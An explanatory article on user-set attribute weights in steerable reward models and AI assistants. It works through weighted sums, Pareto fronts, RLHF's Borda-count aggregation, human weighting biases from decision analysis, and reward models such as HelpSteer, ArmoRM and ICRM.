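# User-set attribute weights in steerable reward models and AI assistants

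## What it means to let a user set the weights

An attribute weight is a number that determines how much one quality of an AI system's answer, such as accuracy, brevity or warmth, counts relative to others. In most systems developers set these weights, usually without writing them down. In some, users set them with a slider, a settings page or a line typed before the question. Researchers have built such controls into large language models, which write answers, and into reward models, which score them. The scores help to train a language model or select among its answers. The controls exist because people who ask the same question often want different answers.

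Suppose a person asks an assistant how a heat pump works and gets two answers. Answer A is careful and long, while answer B is much shorter but skips some of the qualifications. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on brevity, and B scores 0.7 on accuracy and 0.8 on brevity. Which answer is better depends on how much accuracy this person would give up for a quicker read.

A weight makes the exchange explicit. Call the weight on accuracy w and the weight on brevity 1 − w. Each answer then gets a single total, the weighted sum of its scores:

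total = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × brevity

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Total at w = 0.6 | Total at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | **0.78** |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.8 | **0.74** | 0.72 |

A scores 0.2 higher than B on accuracy and 0.5 lower on brevity, so the two answers tie when 0.2w = 0.5(1 − w), which happens at w = 5/7, or about 0.71. Moving the slider from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore changes nothing, while moving it from 0.70 to 0.72 switches the answer from B to A. A user who sets it to 0.6 has said that accuracy matters more than brevity but still gets the less accurate answer, which may surprise them. That result is correct for the weights they chose, because B's large advantage in brevity outweighs its small disadvantage in accuracy.

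Accuracy and brevity are *attributes*, qualities on which an answer can be scored. The list of weights, here (0.6, 0.4), is the *weight vector*. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) follows the usual convention that no weight is negative and that the weights sum to 1. The scores come from a *reward model*, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines as a function that assigns a real number to each pair of prompt and response. This literature treats the language model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. A system can have the policy write several answers and use the weights to pick one, as in the example, or developers can train the policy to write differently under different weights, for instance by making the weight vector part of its input.

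Now add an answer C that scores 0.6 on accuracy and 0.7 on brevity. B beats it on both, so C cannot win under any weights. A and B each beat the other on one attribute, so together they form the *Pareto front* of this small set, the answers that cannot be improved on one attribute without a loss on another. As long as every weight is above zero, the winner of a weighted sum always lies on the front. Changing the weights can select a different answer on the front but cannot move the front itself. To get an answer that is both more accurate than A and shorter than B, the person needs a better model.

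A weight therefore matters only where attributes conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how often they do. They used ratings that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) published in *HelpSteer*, for which about 200 people scored some 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Among pairs of answers whose ratings differed on both attributes being compared, the more helpful answer was less correct in only 3% of cases but longer in 77%. When Tsoi and Dönmez trained a small language model at a range of weights, helpfulness and correctness rose together at every setting, whereas helpfulness and concision traded off, as they had predicted from the conflict rate. A slider between helpfulness and correctness would, in their words, be "a false choice". Their forecast failed on a second dataset, where GPT-4 rather than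 people had supplied the ratings and the trained models produced long, repetitive text that distorted the scores. The conflict rate is therefore a useful but not sufficient first check on which sliders are worth building.

There is also a more basic objection to adding attributes together. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) notes that many pluralist philosophers consider some values incommensurable, meaning that no amount of one makes up for a loss of another. A weighted sum assumes that a large enough gain in one attribute can make up for a loss in any other. That assumption is reasonable for brevity, since nearly everyone will accept a slightly longer answer if it is sufficiently more accurate. The objection is stronger for an attribute like harmlessness, where a person may want a minimum level that holds regardless of gains in other attributes.

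### How ordinary training settles the weights for everybody

Assistants without sliders also reflect a compromise between attributes. Much of it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert notes that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial exposure to text, alongside imitation of good examples and practice on problems with checkable solutions. But RLHF does the most to shape style and subtler preferences, including qualities such as warmth and length.

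An annotator who picks the better of two answers weighs their attributes against each other but reports only the choice. In a linear regression on the *HelpSteer* ratings, a fixed weighted sum of the scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity explained 73% of the variation in overall helpfulness. Nobody chose those weights, because the regression estimated them from the ratings.

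The two answers about the heat pump show what happens when annotators disagree. Say that 60 out of 100 annotators care enough about accuracy to choose A and the other 40 choose B. The standard reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people choose A over B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A reward model fitted to a 60–40 split scores A above B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The last step trains the policy to raise the expected reward, with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If A and B are the only candidates and started out equally likely, the odds of A over B after training are 1.5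 to the power of β. With β at 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the annotators' split. With β at 10, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the 40 people who wanted the short answer almost never see it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and a reward model free to take any shape, the rewards learned in RLHF rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others. Several papers describe the outcome as an average, which is slightly inaccurate. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, says RLHF commits to a "single, developer-chosen average preference". Suppose annotators compare A and B with a compromise answer, M, which scores 0.8 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity. Of 100 annotators, 51 weight accuracy at 0.8 and rank A first, then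 M, then B. The other 49 weight it at 0.7 and rank M first, then B, then A. On average, A wins 51% of its comparisons and M wins 74.5%, because everyone ranks M above B. The reward model therefore ranks M first, although a majority prefers A.

Borda count can be a sensible way to settle a disagreement when everyone must get the same answer. Halpern and colleagues observe that it favours answers few people strongly object to, which is also why its critics complain of blandness. A more serious drawback is that it counts how often an answer wins but ignores by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer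 students lose information they need to see how they could afford college. A true average of benefits might well have favoured mentioning the grant.

User-set weights are meant to avoid pooling different people's judgements. Developers keep a separate score for each attribute, and the system combines the scores only after a particular person has set the weights. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, with one reward model per objective, a weighted sum to combine them, and weights that a user can supply after training without retraining the language model. This is only a partial remedy. If the reward model for "warmth" learns from many annotators who disagree about what warmth is, it still pools their judgements, and the user can only change how much weight the resulting score gets.

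### Weights, target levels and steering strengths

Papers and products use the words "weight", "slider" and "steering" for controls that work in quite different ways.

The heat pump example uses *trade-off weights*. Lee and colleagues state such weights at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train the model on 0.8 times its harmlessness score plus 0.2 times its helpfulness score.

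A *target level* is how much of an attribute the answer should have. Wang and colleagues used a method called SteerLM to train a model that takes target levels as input. By default, they asked it for 4 out of 4 on attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and 0 on humour, creativity and toxicity.

A *steering strength* is a number that software multiplies by a stored direction before adding the result to a model's internal activations as the model writes. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave people a slider from −100 for "budget" to +100 for "luxury" and converted its position into a steering strength.

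Weights, target levels and steering strengths are easiest to tell apart by what zero means. A weight of zero on humour means the person doesn't care whether the answer is funny. A target level of zero means they want no jokes. A steering strength of zero leaves the model's usual amount of humour unchanged, and a negative strength pushes the model towards the opposite. Weights that cannot fall below zero have no equivalent to a negative strength. Of the three settings, only weights let the person express what they would sacrifice. Someone who sets every target level to 4 out of 4 hasn't indicated which attribute to give up when they can't have them all.

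The same numbers can even lead to opposite choices. As weights, (0.6, 0.4) selects answer B. As target levels, they describe an answer with 0.6 accuracy and 0.4 brevity, and A is the closer match, with a mean squared distance of 0.05 from the target, against 0.085 for B. The method of He and colleagues uses a single vector in both ways. The vector weights the objectives during training, and a penalty applies when the model's average rewards stray too far from the vector's values. That may be a reasonable way to train a controllable model, but a user who reads the vector as a statement of importance is also requesting particular levels, perhaps without knowing it.

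Users need to know whether a system responds as intended to whatever control it offers. Tsoi and Dönmez describe a training weight as a real control that does not guarantee a particular result, because the same weight had different effects depending on which data they kept and how the model selected its words.

Even when a system follows its slider settings, weights inferred from people's choices, ratings or messages might serve them better than the weights they state. Bo and colleagues had 14 people try a slider, a short calibration exercise and a chatbot that adjusted itself from their replies. Six gave the slider their highest rating for likely future use, five the self-adjusting chatbot and three the calibration, but the sample is too small to show which approach serves users better.

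It is also still unknown whether people endorse the weights they set once they have seen the effects and had time to think. The person who chose 0.6 and received the less accurate answer might accept that tradeoff, or might say they never intended it. One of the 14 participants said that preferences tend to change over time and wasn't sure they wanted a chatbot to remember theirs at all.

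## What a weight means: units, ranges and trade-offs

A weight of 0.6 on accuracy means little until the user knows how the system scores accuracy and brevity. For the two answers about the heat pump, halving every brevity score changes the winner from B to A, even though the answers are the same and the slider stays at 0.6.

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Total at w = 0.6 | Brevity, halved | New total at w = 0.6 |
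|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.15 | **0.60** |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.8 | **0.74** | 0.40 | 0.58 |

A developer could cause this by accident. Suppose the brevity score falls evenly from 1 for a 100-word answer to 0 for a 600-word one, which makes A 450 words long and B 200. The developer then notices that some answers run past 600 words and moves the zero point to 1,100. A now scores 0.65 on brevity and B scores 0.9. The wider range has shrunk the gap between them from 0.5 to 0.25, just as halving the scores did, and A wins by 0.80 to 0.78. Adding the same amount to every brevity score would not have changed the winner, because both totals would have risen equally.

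What the weights do fix is a rate of exchange between the two scores. Write w₁ for the weight on accuracy and w₂ for the weight on brevity. If accuracy changes by Δa and brevity by Δb, the total stays where it was when

w₁Δa + w₂Δb = 0, or Δb = −(w₁/w₂)Δa

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio w₁/w₂ is 1.5, so a loss of 0.1 in accuracy needs a gain of 0.15 in brevity to offset it. That gain is 75 words on the first word scale and 150 on the second. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 0.2, so brevity must rise by at least 0.3. It rises by 0.5 on the first scale but only 0.25 on the second.

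After halving the brevity scores, the developer would have to double the weight on brevity relative to accuracy to preserve the person's preference. The weights would then be 0.6 for accuracy and 0.8 for brevity, or 0.43 and 0.57 once scaled to sum to 1. Brevity would now have the larger weight, even though the person's preference hasn't changed.

So "accuracy matters most" does not determine a weight. On the original scale, it fits every setting above 0.5, and some of those settings select A while others select B. On the halved scale, accuracy may not even get the larger weight. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states that the weights in any weighted sum must be proportional to the relative value of a unit change in each attribute.

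When people call an attribute important, they often mean something other than its weight. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) discusses bridge designs that all exceed a safety standard by a wide margin. An analyst will give safety almost no weight because the remaining differences in safety hardly matter, but the client is also right to think safety is vital.

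### Asking about swings instead of importance

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with conflicting goals, avoid the problem by asking about specific changes. In one standard method, the trade-off procedure, the analyst finds pairs of options that a person considers equally good and works out the weights from them. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, credit this method to Keeney and Raiffa, and another standard method, swing weighting, to von Winterfeldt and Edwards.

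In swing weighting, the person imagines an option with the worst available value on every attribute and picks the attribute they would most like to raise to its best available value. That change, called a swing, gets 100 points. They rate the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the total to get the weights.

In the heat pump example, the imaginary worst answer has 0.7 accuracy and 0.3 brevity. Raising accuracy to 0.9 turns it into A, and raising brevity to 0.8 turns it into B. Someone with weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on brevity values the accuracy swing at 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the brevity swing at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. They should therefore give brevity 100 points and accuracy 60, which makes the swing weights 0.625 for brevity and 0.375 for accuracy. This is consistent with their higher original weight on accuracy, because brevity has a wider range here.

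This works only if people account for the size of the swing, and experiments show that they do so too little. Monat describes a 1976 study in which Levin, Kim and Corry had college students judge other students' performance from midterm and final exam grades. Changing the range of the grades did not change the weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges under two methods, one in which people stated ratios of importance directly and one that estimated weights by regression. People adjusted too little under both, though the regression weights came closer to adjusting enough.

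Von Nitzsch and Weber also devised an index of the error. For two attributes, it is the change in the ratio of the weights divided by the change that should have occurred, so 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. In Monat's tabulation, their own results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods of eliciting weights in two experiments. Monat puts the index at 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. Fischer argued that people respond to ranges when a task makes them compare differences in value across attributes, which a question about importance doesn't do. A later experiment, reported in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found direct ratings significantly less sensitive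 to range than swing and trade-off weights.

Errors of this size can change which answer a person gets. Rescaling both attributes so that the worse answer scores 0 and the better one scores 1 gives A scores of (1, 0) and B scores of (0, 1). The attribute with more than half the weight then determines which answer wins. A person who starts with a weight of 0.6 on accuracy should lower it to 0.375. The table applies Fischer's figures to that adjustment.

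| Method | Index | Resulting weight on accuracy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | 0.12 | 0.58 | A |
| Swing | 0.62 | 0.49 | B |
| Trade-off | 0.63–0.78 | 0.48–0.44 | B |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.375 | B |

Of the three methods, direct importance ratings are the closest to an ordinary slider, and here they lead to the wrong answer. The other two narrowly lead to the right one, since an index below about 0.56 would also have produced the wrong answer.

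The choice of reference attribute also biases answers to trade-off questions. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people to weigh three attributes of an apartment, and varied whether the reference in each comparison was the attribute the person cared about most or least. This significantly shifted the weights, and using both references reduced the bias.

Monat's remedy is to keep importance ratings but fix the endpoints of each scale. He asks people what values they would call terrible and excellent, regardless of the options available, and scores every option between those two points. He tested this with 42 graduate students and staff comparing three cars priced within $200 of each other. All 42 ranked the cars as he expected with fixed scales and importance ratings, but with swing weights, six put the cheapest car above one that cost $100 more and was at least as good on everything else. Monat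 chose cases where he expected swing weights to do poorly, and in a similar test with electric guitars the two methods did about equally well.

His idea suits a slider because people readily make the kind of judgement it requires. The developer would show sample answers at each end of the scale and keep those ends fixed for every prompt. If a system instead rescales the scores within each batch of candidate answers, accuracy scores of 0.89 and 0.90 can end up a full unit apart. At the same slider position, the amount of brevity given up for a given gain in accuracy would then vary from batch to batch.

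### More sliders, more weight

The list of attributes also affects the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives divided into three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight in total. This effect appeared under several weighting methods, but was somewhat weaker under those that inferred weights from judgements of whole options.

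*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the explanation that people start by dividing the weight equally and then don't move far enough. With two sliders, someone whose considered weight on accuracy is 0.8 but who moves only halfway there from an equal start goes from 0.5 to 0.65 and gets answer B. If "accuracy" is replaced by "factual correctness" and "completeness", and each answer gets its old accuracy score on both, the equal start gives the pair two thirds of the weight. Moving halfway to 0.8 then brings it to 0.73, which selects answer A. A product with sliders for warmth, politeness and empathy but only one for accuracy could lead users to give tone too much weight in the same way.

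It is less clear how many individuals behave this way. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object that researchers drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups, and that such averages tend towards equal weights anyway. A developer can still easily test for the effect by giving some users the split version and others the single slider.

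### What a weighted sum cannot express

Even a person who knows their own priorities perfectly cannot express all of them as a weighted sum, because some answers on the Pareto front can never win, whatever the weights. For example, an answer D that scores 0.78 on accuracy and 0.5 on brevity is more accurate than B and shorter than A, so neither beats it on both attributes. But B beats it by 0.74 to 0.67 at w = 0.6, and A beats it by 0.78 to 0.72 at w = 0.8. At w = 5/7, where A and B tie at 0.73, D gets only 0.70.

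To see why no other setting helps, imagine an assistant that gives A to 40% of the people who ask and B to the other 60%. Its average accuracy is 0.78, the same as D's, and its average brevity is 0.6, which is better than D's. As long as brevity has any weight at all, the mixture's average total is higher than D's total. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it, so either A or B must beat D as well. (If brevity has no weight, A wins outright.)

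A user who reads one answer at a time might still want D, because an assistant that sometimes writes 450 words and sometimes 200 can't replace one that reliably writes 350.

A user might prefer D because they need a minimum level of accuracy. If answers scoring below 0.75 are useless to them, B is unacceptable however short it is. With a *threshold*, the system discards every answer below 0.75 on accuracy and applies the weights to the rest. At w = 0.6, D then beats A by 0.668 to 0.660. Thresholds suit attributes like harmlessness, but they are abrupt, since an error of 0.04 in D's accuracy score would eliminate it. The system also needs a fallback for prompts where no answer passes.

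An answer's *Chebyshev score* is its largest weighted shortfall on any attribute. The shortfall is the gap between the answer's value and the best available value, here 0.9 for accuracy and 0.8 for brevity, and it is multiplied by the attribute's weight. The answer with the lowest score wins. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity, A scores 0.15 because of its length, B scores 0.14 because of its inaccuracy, and D wins with 0.09. D wins at every accuracy weight between 0.6 and about 0.81.

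With suitable weights, this method can reach any answer on the front. But the weights no longer set a rate of exchange between attributes. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, D's score depends entirely on its brevity, so raising its accuracy to 0.9 would not improve the score. The result also depends on the best available values, which a new candidate can change.

Diminishing returns are a further difficulty. In a weighted sum, a rise in accuracy from 0.2 to 0.3 counts for as much as one from 0.8 to 0.9, though the first may rescue a useless answer and the second may go unnoticed. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tackle this by transforming each reward before adding it:

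u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the answer's reward on one attribute, and r_ref is the reward of a reference answer that counts as good enough. σ(r − r_ref) is the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator prefers the answer to the reference, and u is the logarithm of that probability. When r is well below r_ref, u rises almost one-for-one with r, then flattens out as r climbs above r_ref.

Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At a standard setting, training on the raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies them by 1.01.

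The transformation also makes it harder for a high score on one attribute to offset a low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two attributes with one that beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The raw rewards have the same sum for both answers, but after the transformation, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum measures how likely the answer is to be good on every attribute, if the judgements on different attributes are independent for a given answer.

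They tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness, counting an answer as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums, both when they trained a model on it and when they used it to pick the best of up to 191 answers. That measure rewards exactly what the method is designed to produce, and another reward model, not people, judged the answers. The result therefore shows that the method produces balanced answers, but not whether users would prefer them.

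They adjusted the reference values instead of weights because they saw no clear meaning in weighting the transformed rewards. Lowering the reference for helpfulness makes helpfulness "good enough" sooner, so training concentrates on harmlessness. Users of a slider built this way would set what level of an attribute is good enough, which for some attributes may be easier than deciding how much the attribute matters.

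Correlated attributes also distort weighted sums. If "accuracy" and "reliability" scores always move together, a user who weights accuracy, reliability and brevity equally has given two thirds of the total weight to what is really one quality. Unlike the splitting effect, this follows from the arithmetic and not from an error of judgement. The user cannot see it without knowing how the scores correlate.

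### When rough weights are good enough

A sceptic might reply that exact weights rarely matter. The classic evidence is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), which compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a handful of measurements. The figures below are correlations between predicted and actual outcomes. For the random weights, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan drew 10,000 sets per task and fixed only whether each measurement raised or lowered the prediction.

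| Task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat the fitted regression in three tasks out of four. Regression weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases per measurement to do better than equal weights. Quoting his earlier work with Corrigan, he says the lesson is to decide "what variables to look at and then know how to add".

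This result holds only if the measurements are standardised, meaning put on scales with the same average and spread. Dawes calls it nonsensical to add raw test scores to grade averages, which is the same problem as with the halved brevity scores. Each measurement must also count in the right direction, and the measurements must not be negatively correlated with each other.

The last condition is the one that fails when attributes conflict. Suppose one person weights attribute X twice as heavily as Y and another does the reverse. If X and Y are standardised and have correlation ρ, the correlation between the two people's totals is

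(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

At ρ = 0.5 this is 0.93, so the two people would rank most answers alike. At ρ = 0 it is 0.80, the figure Dawes gives. At ρ = −0.5 it falls to 0.50, and at ρ = −0.8 it reaches zero, so knowing one person's totals would not help predict the other's.

Attributes are usually negatively correlated among the answers worth choosing between, because along a Pareto front of two attributes, more of one always means less of the other. Rough weights are fine for helpfulness and correctness, which seldom conflicted in the human ratings that Tsoi and Dönmez analysed, but for accuracy and brevity they can easily select the wrong answer. Dawes was also mostly predicting outcomes that anyone could check later, such as grades. A user's weights define what counts as a good answer, so there is no such outcome for them to predict.

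Dawes's favourite case shows where the choice of weights still matters. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the city could not agree on how to weigh stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. Dawes points out that only eight bullets lay on the Pareto front, so any weighting would have led to one of those eight, but the weights determined which one. Since the experts' ratings of injury and of danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, "equal" weights put about two thirds of the total weight on a single underlying quality.

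## Reward models whose attribute weights can be changed

A system needs a separate score for each attribute before it can apply anyone's weights. These scores usually come from people's ratings. For *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate each answer on five attributes, without comparing it with other answers, and trained a model to predict the ratings. Complexity is how much expertise the answer takes to write and verbosity is how much detail it gives, while helpfulness is closer to an overall verdict.

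Such a reward model is a language model with a different last layer. A language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, h, and normally uses h to predict the next word. The reward model instead has a *regression head* for each attribute, a list of coefficients v that it multiplies by h to get a predicted rating. Training makes the squared error between predicted and actual ratings as small as possible. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the total is

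w₁(v₁·h) + w₂(v₂·h) + … = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)·h

For any fixed set of weights, the separate heads are therefore equivalent to one ordinary reward head. They are useful because anyone can change the weights without retraining the model.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected more careful ratings of answers from stronger models. At least three people rated each of 21,362 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first round to 0.79 in the final dataset, but was still only 0.43 on coherence and complexity and 0.55 on verbosity. Part of the rise came from removing data. The team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations and dropped prompts where helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. The team acknowledges that such differences can reflect individual preferences as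 well as mistakes. A user who shares the discarded annotators' idea of helpfulness can't recover it by changing the weights.

Ratings on a fixed scale are meant to be comparable across prompts, so a system can also apply a threshold to the predicted ratings, such as "at least 3 out of 4 for correctness". Bradley–Terry rewards, which are learned from comparisons between answers, lack this advantage. They only have meaning relative to other answers to the same prompt, because adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

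A developer who wants a single score still has to choose default weights. Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse answer. The table gives the weights they found for their reward model built on Llama 3 70B, Meta's language model. The reward model's card, NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, recommends the same weights for producing a single score.

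| Attribute | Weight | Spread of human ratings (standard deviation) | Weight × spread | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0.76 | −0.30 | 0.06 |

The weight on verbosity is negative, so each extra point of verbosity lowers the total by as much as losing half a point of correctness. The weight can be made positive by scoring brevity instead, as 4 minus verbosity, which turns the −0.4 into +0.4 and adds the same constant to every total. Dividing the weights by their new sum of 2.85 then gives an ordinary weight vector of 0.23, 0.28, 0.16, 0.19 and 0.14.

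These weights reflect what predicts the right choice on a benchmark, which may differ from what a particular user cares about. The clearest example is complexity, which the *HelpSteer2* annotators rated from 0 for language a child could follow to 4 for expert language. A weight of +0.55 therefore favours harder language, but someone who wants a plain explanation of a heat pump would want a negative weight. The developers themselves used a second set of weights to select training data. It ignored complexity and verbosity and kept the other three weights, and they justified it by its performance on RewardBench prompts too.

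With the weights in the table, the 70B model picked the better answer 88.8% of the time. A 340-billion-parameter version, with a weight of −0.33 on verbosity, reached 92.0%. Both figures may be slightly too high if the search for weights used the same prompts as the test. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* reports 94.1% for a later model that combines regression with Bradley–Terry training.

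### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed weight vector gives safety the same weight for a question about explosives as for a maths problem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, made the weights vary with the prompt. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 regression heads trained on eight datasets. A small *gating network* takes the model's representation of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. They trained this network on pairs of answers so that the weighted total would predict the preferred one, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

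ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from. The largest gains were on hard chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while easy chat comparisons fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The results don't include a version with the same 19 heads and fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gating network.

The gating network learns its weights from pooled preferences and has no information about who is asking, so two people who type the same question get the same weights. Weights set by a user reflect that person's preferences but stay the same for every question. A system could combine the two by multiplying the network's weights by the user's adjustments and rescaling. For example, the network might give accuracy and brevity weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on a medical question, and 0.4 and 0.6 in small talk.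 A user who doubles brevity would get 0.67 and 0.33 on the medical question, and 0.25 and 0.75 in small talk. The ArmoRM experiments did not test this, and the user would no longer know how much accuracy the system trades for brevity on any given prompt.

### Why moving one weight may change little

In the *HelpSteer2* ratings, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so changing their relative weights has little effect. If one person gave correctness twice the weight of helpfulness and another did the reverse, their total scores would have a correlation of 0.99 by the formula given earlier, and they would nearly always get the same answer.

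Because these two attributes are correlated, together they have the most influence on the total. Under the default weights, a difference of one standard deviation in their combined contribution changes the total by about 1.8, compared with 0.3 for verbosity. To give verbosity the same influence, a user would have to change its weight from −0.4 to −2.4. Changing the weight on coherence has little effect because the average answer scored 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room for scores to differ.

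Some of this correlation is real. An incorrect answer is rarely helpful, and no method should try to separate the two. Other correlations come from habits of the annotators or of the model, and length is a common cause. Wang, Xiong and colleagues say that most of their attribute scores correlate highly with verbosity. Their remedy is to subtract some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

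corrected score = score − λ × verbosity

They choose λ separately for each attribute, so that the corrected score is uncorrelated with verbosity across a reference dataset. If the attribute and verbosity scores have the same spread and a linear correlation of 0.6, the right λ is 0.6. They use rank correlation instead, which follows the same idea but needs a numerical search. The correction in effect puts a negative weight on verbosity, much like the −0.4 in *HelpSteer2*.

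The correction removes only the average link between length and score, so it penalises useful detail on prompts that need a long answer. It would also cancel the verbosity score, so a product with a length slider would have to keep the uncorrected version.

Better ratings may help more. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity fell from 0.26 in *HelpSteer* to 0.06 in *HelpSteer2*. The two datasets differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the answers and in how the annotators worked, so it is hard to tell which change caused the drop, but it shows that ratings of overall quality need not follow length. UltraFeedback, the reference dataset for ArmoRM's correction, used ratings from GPT-4, which may be one reason length was a bigger problem there.

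Developers can also penalise correlation during training. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models with several scorers, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. The experts have no assigned attributes and learn only from comparisons between answers. Under conventional training, five experts had an average correlation of 0.59, and the router weighted them almost equally. The researchers then penalised correlated experts and even weighting on any one prompt, and added a term that kept every expert in use. With these changes, the correlation fell to 0.01.

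Changing the weights had much more effect with the penalties. Adapting the router to new preferences with 50 examples raised the score on a personalisation benchmark by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for conventional experts. In the five-expert test, the penalties lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, about the same as a single ordinary scorer (70.7%).

These experts would still work poorly as sliders, because they specialised in subjects such as cooking and fiction rather than qualities such as brevity. The same penalty, applied to named attributes, would also weaken the correlation between correctness and helpfulness, which should be correlated. The simplest remedy is to offer one slider for both.

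### Steering with examples instead of numbers

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents ICRM, a reward model that users steer with examples instead of named attributes. ICRM takes a set of example pairs as input, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and scores new answers by the standard the examples imply. For a new pair, it gives the probability that one answer is better and a measure of how much evidence supports that probability.

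During training, a penalty pulls the predictions towards complete uncertainty, and it weakens as the number of examples, N, grows. At the setting they chose, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred answer a probability of

(1 + 10N) / (2 + 10N)

This is 92% with one example and 99% with eight. The model never gains by predicting with certainty, which is meant to stop its scores from growing without limit.

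Examples can reverse ICRM's judgement, which is impossible with a reward model whose preferences are fixed. When the examples favoured more harmful or less honest answers, its preferences matched them on up to 89% of new pairs. Its results on RM-Bench, another test with better and worse answers, are less impressive. Accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with no examples and ArmoRM scored 67.7%.

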